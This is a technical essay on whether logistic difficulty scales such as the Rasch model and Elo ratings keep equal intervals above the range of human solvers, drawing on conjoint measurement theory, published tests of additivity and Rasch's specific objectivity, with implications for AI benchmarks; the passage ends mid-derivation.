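# Whether logistic difficulty scales stay interval-valued beyond the human range

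## Logits, Elo points and what an interval scale claims

A difficulty scale places problems, and the people or programs that attempt them, on a single line. Testing bodies use such scales to compare pupils who sat different exams. Chess federations rate players on a similar scale, and AI researchers have borrowed from both to rank models and benchmark problems. Many of these scales use the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts the gap between two positions into a chance of success. Users tend to assume that equal gaps mean equal differences in difficulty, so that the step from 1 to 2 is the same increase as the step from 6 to 7. This assumption is most difficult to check for problems that no human can solve, where the data come from a few machines or do not exist.

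Studies that train an AI model on easy problems and test it on hard ones use a difficulty scale to measure how far the skill carries, so their results depend on whether the scale's intervals are equal. Claims about the pace of AI progress often use points per year. If a point near the top of the scale represents more difficulty than a point lower down, a steady yearly gain could hide an acceleration, and if it represents less, a slowdown.

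### The Rasch model

An *item* is a problem that a solver gets right or wrong, and a *solver* is any person or AI model that attempts items. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed the simplest logistic model of their meeting in 1960. It belongs to a family called item response theory, which also underlies large school surveys such as PISA. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, write the Rasch model as

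$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}$$

where $P$ is the chance that the solver gets the item right, $\theta$ is the solver's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. The odds of success are $P/(1-P)$. Take their natural logarithm and the curve becomes a subtraction:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b$$

The unit of this scale is the *logit*, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by $e$, about 2.72. A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. That chance rises to 73% for a solver 1 logit above the item, 88% at 2 logits and 98% at 4 logits. The curve is symmetric, so a solver 4 logits below an item succeeds a little less than 2% of the time.

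The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the zero of the scale is a convention. The steepness of the curve matters more. Chen and colleagues also describe a two-parameter model in which each item has its own steepness, or *discrimination*, so the same gain in ability adds more logits on a steep item than on a shallow one. The Rasch model has one steepness for all items. Without that restriction, "one logit harder" would not mean the same thing for every solver.

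### The same curve in chess

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. Elo himself started from the normal curve, but the version now most familiar is logistic:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two players' ratings, and $E_A$ is player A's expected score, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If $g$ is a gap in logits and $D$ is the same gap in Elo points, then $e^{g} = 10^{D/400}$. It follows that $D = (400/\ln 10)\,g$, so one logit is about 174 Elo points.

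| Gap in logits | Gap in Elo points | Odds | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 174 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 347 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 695 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, showed that the Rasch model, which compares solvers with items, has the same structure as the Bradley–Terry model for paired comparisons, with the solver taking the place of the second object in the pair. The logistic Elo formula, which compares players with players, is a rescaled case of Bradley–Terry. One can therefore treat an attempt at a problem as a game between solver and problem, and give the problem an Elo rating.

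In practice, the difference matters at the top of the scale. Two chess engines that beat every human can still play each other, and we can estimate their relative strength from those games. There is no equivalent match between two problems that no solver can solve, so solvers' results can't tell us which is harder or by how much.

### What makes a scale an interval scale

The vocabulary for this question comes from a quarrel about loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its 19 members never agreed. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that they were really arguing about the word "measurement", and that there are several kinds. He sorted scales by the changes one may make to the numbers without losing what they represent. Apart from mere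 labels, such as the numbers on football shirts, there are these:

- On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order is allowed. His example is the hardness of minerals.
- On an *interval scale*, one may multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, $x' = ax + b$, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Equal differences stay equal. The zero and the unit are free, and nothing else is.
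- On a ratio scale, such as length or weight, one may only multiply, $x' = ax$, because zero has a meaning of its own.

Three items at difficulties 2, 4 and 6 are evenly spaced. Doubling each value and adding 30 gives 34, 38 and 42, which are still evenly spaced. Squaring the original values gives 4, 16 and 36, which preserves the order but makes the lower gap 12 and the upper gap 20. Stevens proposes testing a scale by squaring or cubing its values. If the scale still serves its purpose afterward, it is not an interval scale.

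Elo classed his own scale as an interval scale. We can apply the test to it with a novice rated 1000, an expert rated 2000 and a world champion rated 2700. The expert is 1000 points above the novice, and the champion is 700 above the expert. If we replace every rating $R$ with $r = 10^{(R-1000)/400}$, the novice is at 1, the expert at 316 and the champion at about 17,800. The formula for the expected score becomes $r_A/(r_A+r_B)$, which gives exactly the same prediction for every game. But the gap from expert to champion, which was smaller than the gap from novice to expert, is now about 55 times as large.

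Both sets of numbers predict the same game results, so no amount of game results can favour one set over the other. Anyone who prefers the Elo version and says that its equal gaps are equal amounts of skill needs a further reason. Narens (1981) points out more generally that treating a type of scale as the proper one for a variable involves making empirical assumptions about that variable.

### Three meanings of "equal gap"

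The reason depends on what "equal" means, and people who use these scales slide between three meanings.

Under the Rasch model, raising an item's difficulty by one logit divides any solver's odds of success by 2.72, wherever the item is on the scale. For a solver of ability 2, moving from difficulty 1 to difficulty 2 lowers the chance of success from 73% to 50%, while moving from difficulty 6 to difficulty 7 lowers it from 1.8% to 0.7%. The drops differ greatly in percentage points, but the odds fall by the same factor. This follows directly from the model's formula. It applies to real solvers only if their success rates follow the model's curve even where successes are very rare, and that assumption could fail.

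Equal intervals can be defined in an additive representation without using log-odds. Suppose a weaker solver does exactly as well on item A as a stronger solver does on the harder item B. The extra difficulty of B then offsets the stronger solver's extra ability. If the weaker solver also does exactly as well on item C as the stronger one does on D, the step from C to D offsets the same difference in ability, so it is as large as the step from A to B. This argument does not depend on a particular *link function*, the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. It does require ability and difficulty to combine by addition, and conjoint measurement is the theory of when the ordering of results can establish that. It also requires solvers whose success rates on the hard pair are high enough to compare.

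Equal steps on a scale can mean equal amounts of an outside quantity, such as handicap stones in Go, hours of work on a problem, or positions searched by a chess engine. Stevens describes temperature this way: equal intervals on a thermometer correspond to equal volumes of expansion. The Rasch formula does not imply that a logit corresponds to a fixed number of hours. Suppose each extra logit of difficulty doubles the time a competent person needs, and an item at difficulty 1 takes one hour. Items at difficulties 2, 6 and 7 then take 2, 32 and 64 hours. The steps from 1 to 2 and from 6 to 7 are equal in log-odds, and both double the time, but the first adds one hour and the second adds 32.

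A scale can be valid in one of these senses and useless in another. Sound, for example, can be measured in decibels, which follow the logarithm of physical intensity, or in sones, which Stevens based on listeners' judgments of how many times louder one tone is than another. Equal steps on one scale are unequal on the other, though neither scale is wrong. Similarly, showing that steps are equal in log-odds doesn't show that they represent equal amounts of work.

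### The human range and what lies above it

Suppose that 100 people of the same ability attempt an item. The usual estimate of its difficulty is the maximum-likelihood one, the value that would have made the actual results most probable. If $K$ of the 100 succeed, it comes out at

$$b = \theta + \ln\frac{100-K}{K}$$

If solvers succeed in 50 of 100 attempts at an item, its difficulty equals their ability. With 10 successes the item is 2.2 logits above them, and with one success it is 4.6 logits above. The standard error grows from 0.2 logits at 50 successes to about 1 logit at one success. Much harder items require a prohibitive number of attempts, because the expected success rate is about one in 400 at 6 logits above the solvers and about one in 3,000 at 8 logits.

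The *human range* is the part of the scale where some human solvers succeed often enough to locate items in this way. Its upper edge is imprecise and depends on how good the best humans are and how many of them try. A problem that only three people alive can solve is barely inside the range, if at all.

Above that edge, two situations need different treatment. In the first, machines solve the item and humans do not. An analyst can still fit the Rasch model to the response data, but the item's position now depends on the machines' responses. Human failures put a lower bound on its difficulty but no upper bound. If 100 people of equal ability all fail, a difficulty less than about 3.5 logits above their ability is implausible, because at 3.5 logits the chance of 100 straight failures is only 5%.

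Even with data, a Rasch model may not give finite estimates. In *Extreme scores*, part of the manual for the Rasch program Winsteps, Linacre explains that the program sets aside every item that all solvers got right or all got wrong, and every solver with a perfect or zero score, because none of these has a finite estimate. Removing them can leave other items and solvers with extreme scores, so the program removes those too. Suppose the weakest of three AI models solves item 1, the middle one solves items 1 and 2, and the strongest solves items 1, 2 and 3. The program removes items and models until none remain, then reports that it cannot estimate the measures. This pattern hardly ever occurs with thousands of pupils, but it easily could with a handful of models of very unequal strength.

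In the other situation nobody succeeds, human or machine. Put $K = 0$ into the formula above and the difficulty is infinite. The same happens when the solvers differ in ability. The probability that all of them fail is

$$\prod_i \frac{1}{1+e^{\theta_i-b}}$$

and every factor in this product rises towards 1 as $b$ grows. However high one places the item, placing it higher fits the failures slightly better. Chess has the same problem with a player who wins every game, and FIDE deals with it by convention: a perfect score counts as a lead of 800 points, or 4.6 logits.

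One convention among psychometricians is to credit an item that nobody solved with a fraction of a success. In the example with 100 solvers, half a success puts the item 5.3 logits above them. A fraction of 0.3, which Winsteps' help page *Xtreme (extreme score adjustment)* gives as the default for the related program Facets, puts it at 5.8. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, compares several such methods and offers a rule of thumb that an extreme score should be placed at least one logit beyond the nearest non-extreme score, and that going past 1.2 logits requires convincing justification.

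Wright acknowledges that all the methods for producing these numbers express a prior belief that the item is probably only slightly too hard for the people taking the test, because nobody would have included it without thinking it relevant to them. This is sensible for a school exam but not for a list of open problems in mathematics, which people often put there because long effort has failed to solve them. Under Wright's rule, two problems that the same solvers have failed to solve receive the same difficulty, even if one is solved next month and the other stays unsolved for a century.

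A more formal prior does not remove the problem. We can give the unsolved item a bell-shaped prior centred on the ability of the 100 solvers, then take its most probable difficulty after all 100 fail. That estimate is 4.5 logits above the solvers' ability if the prior's standard deviation is 2 logits, 5.6 if it is 4, and 7.2 if it is 10. The failures are the same in each case, so the 2.7-logit gap between the lowest and highest estimates, about 480 Elo points, comes entirely from the width of the prior.

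The remaining option is to predict difficulty from something other than solvers' results, such as experts' estimates of the working time. An analyst can fit a prediction rule to the solved items and apply it to the unsolved ones. This gives different unsolved items different positions, but the spacing between them comes from the predictor and a rule that nobody has been able to check on items that hard.

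## What the theory of conjoint measurement proves about equal gaps

Equal units of length rest on a physical operation. Two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod, so the second metre is as long as the first. Nobody has found a comparable way to join two people's abilities, so many scientists once concluded that psychological scales could only be ordinal. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that this does not follow, because when two factors jointly produce an effect, trade-offs between them can take the place of joining. The French economist Gérard Debreu had reached a similar result in 1960.

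For a difficulty scale, the two factors are the solver's ability and the item's difficulty, and the effect is the success rate. Conjoint measurement uses only the order of the success rates across pairs of solver and item, not the sizes of the differences between them.

### From order to equal intervals

Luce (1965), in *A "Fundamental" Axiomatization of Multiplicative Power Relations Among Three Variables*, restates the theory as four axioms. Applied to solvers and items, they are:

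- Ordering. Of any two solver–item pairs, one has the higher success rate or the two are equal, and these comparisons never run in a circle.
- Solvability. Given a solver and two items, some solver does exactly as well on the second item as the given solver does on the first. Given two solvers and an item, some other item produces a match in the same way.
- Double cancellation, an ordering condition that the next paragraphs derive.
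- The Archimedean condition. A chain of equal steps, if it is long enough, passes any solver and any item. An item that no solver of any strength could solve, such as a request to prove a false theorem, has no place on the line.

These conditions also imply independence, which means that all solvers share one order of item difficulty and all items share one order of solver strength. The two-parameter model, in which each item has its own discrimination, can violate independence. Suppose one item has discrimination 0.5 and difficulty 0, and another has discrimination 2 and difficulty −0.5. A solver of ability −2 gets the first item right 27% of the time and the second 5% of the time. A solver of ability 2 gets them right 73% and 99% of the time. The second item is therefore harder for the weaker solver but easier for the stronger one.

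Independence gives an order of solvers and an order of items, and nothing more. The evidence that the two factors add comes from double cancellation. Suppose that solver A does at least as well on item 2 as solver B does on item 1, and that B does at least as well on item 3 as solver C does on item 2. If success depends on ability minus difficulty, then

$$\theta_A-b_2\ \ge\ \theta_B-b_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_B-b_3\ \ge\ \theta_C-b_2$$

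Add the two inequalities. Both $\theta_B$ and $b_2$ appear on each side and cancel, which leaves

$$\theta_A-b_3\ \ge\ \theta_C-b_1$$

So A must do at least as well on item 3 as C does on item 1. That is a prediction about two success rates that the premises never mentioned, and it can fail:

| Solver | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 60% | 33% |
| B | 55% | 43% | 30% |
| C | 35% | 25% | 16% |

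These invented rates satisfy independence, since A beats B and B beats C on every item, and every solver finds the items harder from left to right. Both premises of double cancellation also hold (60% against 55%, and 30% against 25%). Double cancellation then requires A's rate on item 3 to be at least C's rate on item 1, but A's is 33% and C's is 35%. No choice of abilities, difficulties and increasing curve can therefore reproduce this table, so it has no additive scale.

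When all four axioms hold, Luce and Tukey's theorem guarantees numbers for the solvers and the items such that one pair has a higher success rate than another exactly when its ability minus its difficulty is larger. Any other numbers that achieve this have the form

$$\theta'=\alpha\theta+\beta_1,\qquad b'=\alpha b+\beta_2$$

with the same positive $\alpha$ in both. The two zeros and one common unit are free, and everything else is fixed. This is an interval scale in Stevens's sense, derived from order alone.

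The axioms do not include the logistic curve. Once abilities and difficulties have been assigned values, an analyst can plot success rates against the differences between ability and difficulty and read the link function from the graph, which may or may not be logistic.

### A check with two solvers and three items

A small case shows how the equality arises. Solver A gets item 1 right 70% of the time and item 2 right 40% of the time. A stronger solver, B, gets item 2 right 70% of the time and item 3 right 40% of the time. Suppose one increasing curve $F$ turns ability minus difficulty into a success rate for every pair. Equal rates then mean equal differences:

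$$\theta_A-b_1=\theta_B-b_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta_A-b_2=\theta_B-b_3$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $b_2-b_1=b_3-b_2$, so the step from item 1 to item 2 equals the step from item 2 to item 3, whatever $F$ is. The size of the steps does depend on $F$. Each is 1.25 logits on the logistic curve and 0.78 standard deviations on the normal curve that some psychometricians use instead.

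The argument assumes that a single curve covers all the pairs, and four success rates are too few to test that. More solvers make a test possible. If solver D does as well on item 1 as solver E does on item 2, D's rate on item 2 must match E's rate on item 3. Suppose D scores 50% on item 1 and E scores 50% on item 2. If D scores 22% on item 2, E should also score 22% on item 3. If E scores 35% instead, and the difference is too large to be chance, the steps match for one pair of solvers but not for another. This could happen if item 3 has a lower discrimination than the others.

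### Above the strongest solver

Adding an item 4 at the same spacing requires a solver who gets item 3 right 70% of the time and item 4 right 40% of the time. This solver must be stronger than B by as much as B is stronger than A. Each further item requires another solver, stronger again by the same amount. At these rates, the chain ends one step above the hardest item that the strongest solver gets right 70% of the time.

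Including lower success rates lengthens the chain a little. If the curve is logistic, the strongest solver's success rates on a series of items, each one step harder than the last, are 70%, 40%, 16%, 5.2%, 1.5% and 0.44%. Confirming the later steps would require weaker solvers with the same low rates on easier items. A standard error of 0.3 logits requires about 50 attempts at a rate of 40%, 750 at 1.5% and 2,500 at 0.44%. People remember a problem they have already tried, so one person cannot provide thousands of independent attempts at it. A program can start afresh each time, so the check is more practical for programs than for people.

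Without matching rates, the size of a step depends on the assumed curve. On the logistic curve, the drop from 1.5% to 0.44% is as large a step as the drop from 70% to 40%. On the normal curve, it is about three-fifths as large. Someone who has only the strongest solver's results on the hardest items therefore has to choose a curve before comparing the spacing of those items.

The same thing can happen lower on the scale when solvers are few and items far apart. Suppose the weaker of two solvers gets three items right 73%, 27% and 5% of the time, and the stronger gets them right 88%, 50% and 12% of the time. The Rasch model fits these rates perfectly and makes both gaps between items 2 logits. But no two rates are equal, so their order shows only that each gap is larger than the difference between the two solvers, because the weaker solver does better on each item than the stronger one does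 on the next. A different increasing curve, very flat in its lower part, reproduces all six rates but makes the gap between the two harder items fifty times the gap between the two easier ones. This set of comparisons therefore does not fix an additive scale up to its zeros and unit. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* (1988) began the study of when a finite set does.

Solvability also fails at the top of the range, because it would require a solver who does as well on a harder item as the strongest solver does on an easier one, and no such solver exists. Later versions of the theory weaken this axiom so that it only has to hold between levels already present. This preserves the result within the solvers' range but doesn't extend it above that range.

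On items that nobody solves, every solver has an observed success rate of zero. The true rates are presumably small and unequal, with too few attempts to separate them. If so, the zeros provide no order, and the theory, which depends on order, cannot be applied to these items. Treating the zeros as true rates would require all the items to have the same difficulty. It would also make solvers who differ on easier items tie on these, which an additive scale does not allow.

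### Addition or multiplication

Even where all the axioms hold, the word "interval" depends on a choice that the data do not make. The exponential change that left the Elo predictions intact turns any additive scale into a multiplicative one. Write $a=e^{\theta}$ for ability and $d=e^{b}$ for difficulty, and the Rasch model becomes

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{a}{d}$$

Steps that were equal differences are now equal ratios.

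Luce's main example is kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. A ranking of moving objects by kinetic energy satisfies the axioms, so it gives mass an additive scale on which objects of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms are evenly spaced. The multiplicative version comes closer to ordinary mass, but Luce points out that it is unique only up to a unit and an exponent common to both factors. The ranking alone cannot show whether to write the mass as $m$, $m^2$ or $\sqrt m$. Physicists can justify choosing kilograms separately, by putting two masses together and weighing the pair, but difficulty has no such second operation.

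How much this matters depends on how the numbers are used. In both forms, the step from item 1 to item 2 offsets the same advantage in ability as the step from item 2 to item 3, so a claim limited to that equality holds in either form. Averages, however, depend on the form. The mean of two items at 1 and 7 logits is 4 logits, but averaging their multiplicative values and converting back gives 6.3 logits. A trend that climbs one logit a year is a straight line in the additive form and exponential growth in the multiplicative form, so calling progress "linear" assumes the additive form, which the success rates do not establish.

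The same paper by Luce bears on whether equal steps on the scale correspond to equal amounts of something outside it, such as working time. When a factor has both a conjoint scale and a scale that comes from joining objects, the two are only guaranteed to agree on order unless a further axiom links them. For difficulty, that link would require evidence that doubling the hours a problem needs always offsets the same difference in ability, whether the problem takes one hour or a thousand. This evidence, too, requires solvers who sometimes succeed on the long problems.

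### Two data sets put to the test

Luce and Tukey's axioms concern exact orderings, but real success rates contain chance error. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) presented the Rasch model as a way to deal with this error. The model is additive in ability and difficulty, and it is probabilistic, so ordinary statistics can test its fit. They then analysed two data sets both by checking the axioms and by testing the fit of the Rasch model.

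One data set came from the United States Board of Parole and covered nine yes-or-no facts about each of 490 released prisoners, such as whether the person had finished school or had a history of drug use. The nine facts served as items, and the "ability" was the prospect of completing parole without a violation. The other data set, one of Rasch's examples, came from an intelligence subtest taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits. Its 16 items were pooled into seven groups. In both tables, each row was a group of people with the same total score, and the cells were the proportions who got each item right.

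The program MONANOVA searched for the increasing transformation that made each table most nearly additive, without assuming a logistic curve. It reports the remaining misfit as "stress", which is zero for a perfectly additive table. The three researchers also checked every combination of three rows and three columns for violations of double cancellation. They gave most weight to the direction of the test that does not follow from the order of the rows and columns.

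| | Parole records | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 27.1% | 9.5% |
| Double cancellation violated, share of testable cases | 24% | 11% |
| Correlation of MONANOVA and Rasch abilities | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Correlation of MONANOVA and Rasch item values | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Slope of MONANOVA on Rasch values, abilities | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Slope of MONANOVA on Rasch values, items | 0.72 | 0.92 |

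If ability and difficulty share one unit on both scales, the two slopes for a data set should be equal, and for the recruits they nearly are.

Perline and colleagues conclude that the recruits' results are reasonably additive and the parole records are not. Yet the correlations between the MONANOVA and Rasch results are almost perfect for both data sets, even though a quarter of the testable cases in the parole records break double cancellation. Each program fits the best additive description it can find, so their results can agree closely even when no additive description is right. The parole records also passed the Rasch model's overall test of fit, but a separate test, which compared people with low and high scores, rejected stable difficulties for six of the nine items.

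The recruits' 11% compares well with the parole figure but is high next to the violation rates of 0.2% to 2.6% in an experiment the paper cites on how loudness combines across the two ears. Chance error may account for much of the difference, since only 17 recruits scored 14 and only 10 scored 15. In the group of 10, one person moves a proportion by ten percentage points. Perline and colleagues had no way to calculate how many violations chance would produce, but Karabatsos and Domingue later supplied statistical tests for that purpose.

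In the recruits' table, men with total scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 differ on the easier items, but the proportion correct on the hardest group of items is 0.00 at all four scores. MONANOVA could place those items only because stronger recruits succeeded on them. Eight of the released prisoners had perfect scores, so the researchers left them out.

The design is also somewhat circular. Ideally, the test would use each person's chance of success on each item, but nobody can observe that chance from a single attempt. Perline and colleagues therefore treated people with the same total score as equally able. They acknowledge that only the Rasch model justifies this, so their test of additivity relies on an assumption of the model it is meant to test.

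### Whether a fitted Rasch model is conjoint measurement

Some advocates of the Rasch model go much further than the 1979 paper. In Linacre and Fisher's *Harvey Goldstein's Objections to Rasch Measurement*, a reply to a statistician who had criticised the model, Linacre argues that most physical measurement rests on additivity, that Rasch values can be shown to be additive, and that they therefore have the practical status of physical measures. But the additivity comes from the formula, so a computer program will produce additive values for the parole records as readily as for the recruits. Salzberger (2010), also an advocate, is more careful in *Does the Rasch Model Convert an Ordinal Scale into an Interval Scale?* He treats a total score as only a count of correct answers, from which one can infer an interval measure only if the data fit the model.

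The psychometrician Andrew Kyngdon objected in 2008 that even good fit is not enough. He applied the representational theory of measurement, in which measuring means mapping an empirical relational system onto numbers. Such a system consists of objects and the relations between them, for example rods, some of which are longer than others. Kyngdon argued that the Rasch model has no genuine system of this kind to map. An examiner observes a person getting an item right or wrong, but the axioms concern relations between probabilities, which belong to the model.

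Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, agree with Kyngdon that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint representation, but they deny that it could never do so. They say the answer depends on what one accepts as an empirical relational system, which is an unsettled philosophical question, and that Kyngdon's reading may be too strict.

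Vessonen's later reply, *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement*, softens the disagreement by making a weaker claim for the Rasch model. Vessonen thinks the two sides mean different things when they say that the model "instantiates" conjoint measurement. The theorems of conjoint measurement show that if an attribute has a certain structure, an interval scale can represent it. The Rasch model describes an attribute with that structure, so good fit is evidence, but not proof, that the measured attribute has it.

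This seems right, but the strength of the conclusion depends on the range of difficulties over which the evidence was collected. The model's fit among Danish recruits supports equal intervals over the difficulties that the recruits could sometimes manage. It is weak evidence about much harder items, because the model predicts that the recruits would almost certainly fail them, and that prediction would come true for nearly any spacing.

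Kyngdon's objection is also weaker for machines than for people, because a researcher can run the same program on the same item a thousand times and count the successes. Unless the count is zero, the researcher can observe almost directly whether one program solves item 1 more often than another program solves item 2, without grouping solvers by their total scores.

### Michell's "Rasch paradox"

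Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, raised a different objection, which starts from response error. In most sciences, less error means better measurement, but removing the error from the Rasch model destroys the interval scale. Michell and Kyngdon also both doubt that standard psychometric methods show mental attributes to be quantities. According to the textbook chapter *Measurement Theory*, the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma thought this position would demand major changes in psychology.

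If the curve has steepness $\alpha$, the log-odds of success are $\alpha(\theta-b)$. With $\alpha=1$, a solver one unit below an item succeeds 27% of the time, and a solver two units below succeeds 12% of the time. With $\alpha=10$, the first rate is under 0.005% and the second is practically zero. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every solver passes every item below their ability and fails every item above it. Items at 1, 2 and 3 then produce the same pattern of results as items at 1, 2 and 300, so the results show only which items are harder. Michell found it paradoxical that the information about distance comes entirely from the error.

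Error can carry information, because noise can reveal a quantity that a coarse instrument hides. A scale that rounds to whole kilograms shows 2 every time for a parcel of 2.3 kilograms. If vibration shifts each weighing by a uniformly random amount of up to half a kilogram either way, the scale shows 3 in 30% of weighings and 2 in the rest, so the average reading is 2.3.

But this works because we know how the vibration behaves, including that it is the same for light and heavy parcels. Nobody has that knowledge about solvers. In high jump, for example, raising the bar by 10 centimetres lowers each jumper's odds of clearing it by some factor. If jumpers' performances vary by the same number of centimetres at every height, that factor is constant and logits are proportional to centimetres. If the variation grows in proportion to the height, logits follow the logarithm of the height. The Rasch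 model can fit perfectly in both cases, and we can distinguish them only by measuring the heights. A logit is a distance relative to the variation in performance, so equal logits are equal amounts of the underlying quantity only if that variation is constant.

Another answer is that variation in success need not be error. A person who solves half of the crosswords of a certain kind may have no exact level of ability hidden behind the failures. The 50% rate may itself be the fact of interest, and conjoint measurement needs only the order of such rates. On this view, Michell's limit describes a different kind of solver, one with less to measure, so the scale would be expected to lose information. This answer supports equal gaps in an additive representation but leaves open whether they are equal amounts of anything else.

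Michell has since turned against the wider framework. Michell (2020), in *Representational measurement theory*, asks whether that theory is finished and describes how Stevens used its view of measurement as numerical coding to endorse psychology's ambition to be a quantitative science. If the theory is wrong, Kyngdon's objection to the Rasch model loses its basis, since he faulted the model for failing to meet the theory's standard. The paradox would remain, because it depends only on the model's formula.

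Michell's error-free solvers also occur in practice at the top of a difficulty scale. The three AI models whose results left Winsteps with nothing to estimate are examples, since each solved every item up to a certain one and none beyond it. Their results put the items in order but contain no information about the distances between them. Running the models again helps only if the results differ between runs.

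## Rasch's argument from comparisons that do not depend on the solver

In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading had developed in 125 former Copenhagen pupils who had had serious difficulties with it, and Georg Rasch was given the task of finding out. The pupils' old test results were hard to compare because each pupil had moved on to harder texts over the years. A pupil who made ten mistakes in an easy text and later ten in a hard one had improved, but the counts did not show by how much.

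In *On Specific Objectivity*, Rasch (1977) describes testing about 500 schoolchildren on two or three of the texts each. He plotted each child's mistakes in one text against their mistakes in another, and the points scattered around a straight line through the origin. The ratio of mistakes in the harder text to mistakes in the easier one was roughly the same for good and poor readers, so it compares the two texts without reference to any particular child.

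In 1959 Rasch explained the mathematics to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who was astonished that the person's ability had dropped out of the formula. A few days later Rasch realised why this mattered and began looking for every model with the same property. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, Rasch (1961) states the requirement for tests in general. A comparison of two items should not depend on which solvers took part or which other items were compared, and a comparison of two solvers should not depend on the items or the other solvers. He later named this *specific objectivity*.

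### How ability cancels

Suppose a solver of ability $\theta$ attempts items $i$ and $j$, and the result on one does not affect the result on the other. Under the Rasch model, the chances of getting exactly one of them right are

$$P(\text{only } i)=\frac{e^{\theta-b_i}}{(1+e^{\theta-b_i})(1+e^{\theta-b_j})}$$

$$P(\text{only } j)=\frac{e^{\theta-b_j}}{(1+e^{\theta-b_i})(1+e^{\theta-b_j})}$$

The denominators are the same, so dividing the first chance by the second leaves

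$$\frac{P(\text{only } i)}{P(\text{only } j)}=e^{\,b_j-b_i}$$

The ability $\theta$ cancels, so among solvers who get exactly one of the two items right, the odds that they got $i$ right depend only on the gap in difficulty, whatever the solvers' abilities. If $N_i$ solvers got only $i$ right and $N_j$ got only $j$ right, the estimated gap is $\ln(N_i/N_j)$.

For a gap of one logit the odds are 2.72 to 1. Of 100 solvers who get exactly one item right, about 73 get the easier one and 27 the harder one. With items at difficulties 1 and 2, the split is the same for solvers of very different ability:

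| Solver's ability | Easier item right | Harder item right | Exactly one right | Easier one, among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| −2 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 73% |
| −6 | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 73% |

Weak solvers therefore yield the same comparison of the two items as strong ones, but they rarely produce a usable result, because solvers who get both items right or both wrong contribute nothing. Collecting 100 usable results takes about 200 solvers of ability 2, 1,600 of ability −2, or 80,000 of ability −6.

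Rasch illustrates this with two ashtrays dropped from six heights. Both survive the two lowest drops and both break in the two highest, so only the middle heights show that the heavier ashtray is sturdier. Likewise, if two problems defeat every solver, the results can't show which is harder.

### Building long gaps from short ones

When two items are six logits apart, a solver who gets exactly one of them right is about 400 times as likely to have got the easier one. Among 400 such solvers, we should expect only one to have got the harder one. If one more strong solver gets the harder item right but makes a careless mistake on the easier one, that number doubles and the estimated gap drops from 6.0 to 5.3 logits.

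Comparing the outer items through intermediate ones is more practical. Two intermediate items divide the six logits into three gaps of two, each with odds of 7.4 to 1, which multiply to about 400 to 1 over the whole gap. Estimating that gap with a standard error of 0.3 logits takes about 4,500 usable results if we compare the outer items directly, and about 950 in total if we use the two intermediate items with separate solvers for each link.

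Rasch likens this to measuring the distance from A to C on a straight line, which one can do directly or by measuring from A to B and then from B to C. For three items of increasing difficulty, the claim is

$$\text{gap}(i,k)=\text{gap}(i,j)+\text{gap}(j,k)$$

Checking whether the gaps between items add up tests the logistic curve only if the gaps are estimated from solvers of different ability. Among equally able solvers, the estimated gap between two items is the difference between the solvers' log-odds of success on each, so the gaps add up whatever the shape of the curve.

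Suppose instead that the true curve is normal and three items lie at 0, 2 and 4 standard deviations. Solvers at 1 compare the lower two items and find a gap of 3.3 logits. Solvers at 3 compare the upper two and also find 3.3, so the chain gives 6.7 after rounding. Solvers at 2 who compare the outer items directly find 7.5. The equation fails, as it should, but detecting the failure requires distinguishing odds of about 800 to 1 from odds of about 1,800 to 1, which takes thousands of attempts. With items only one standard deviation apart, the chain gives 3.2 logits and the direct comparison 3.3. The test therefore takes few attempts over short distances, where it can barely tell the curves apart, and many over long ones.

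At the top of the scale, each link needs solvers who sometimes get only the easier item right and sometimes only the harder one. If the best solvers never get the harder item right, the estimated gap is infinite. If they solve neither item, there are no results to count. Rasch's general account has a counterpart to the solvability axiom. Comparing two items means finding, for any given success rate, a solver who achieves it on each. Where no such solver exists, he says, the comparison cannot always be made.

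Errors also build up along the chain. If each link has an independent error with a standard error of 0.2 logits, the estimated difficulty of an item nine links above the starting point has a standard error of 0.6 logits.

### Why the curve has to be logistic

The cancellation shows that the Rasch model makes comparisons independent of the solver. Its advocates also claim that no other model for right-or-wrong answers does so.

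Douglas and Wright (1986), in *The Two Category Model for Objective Measurement*, start with one solver and two items. Of the four possible outcomes, only the two in which the results differ can separate the items. Douglas and Wright conclude that a comparison must rest on the odds between those two outcomes, and they require these odds to be the same for every solver. In symbols, for any items $i$ and $j$,

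$$\frac{P_i(\theta)}{1-P_i(\theta)}\bigg/\frac{P_j(\theta)}{1-P_j(\theta)}\quad\text{does not depend on }\theta$$

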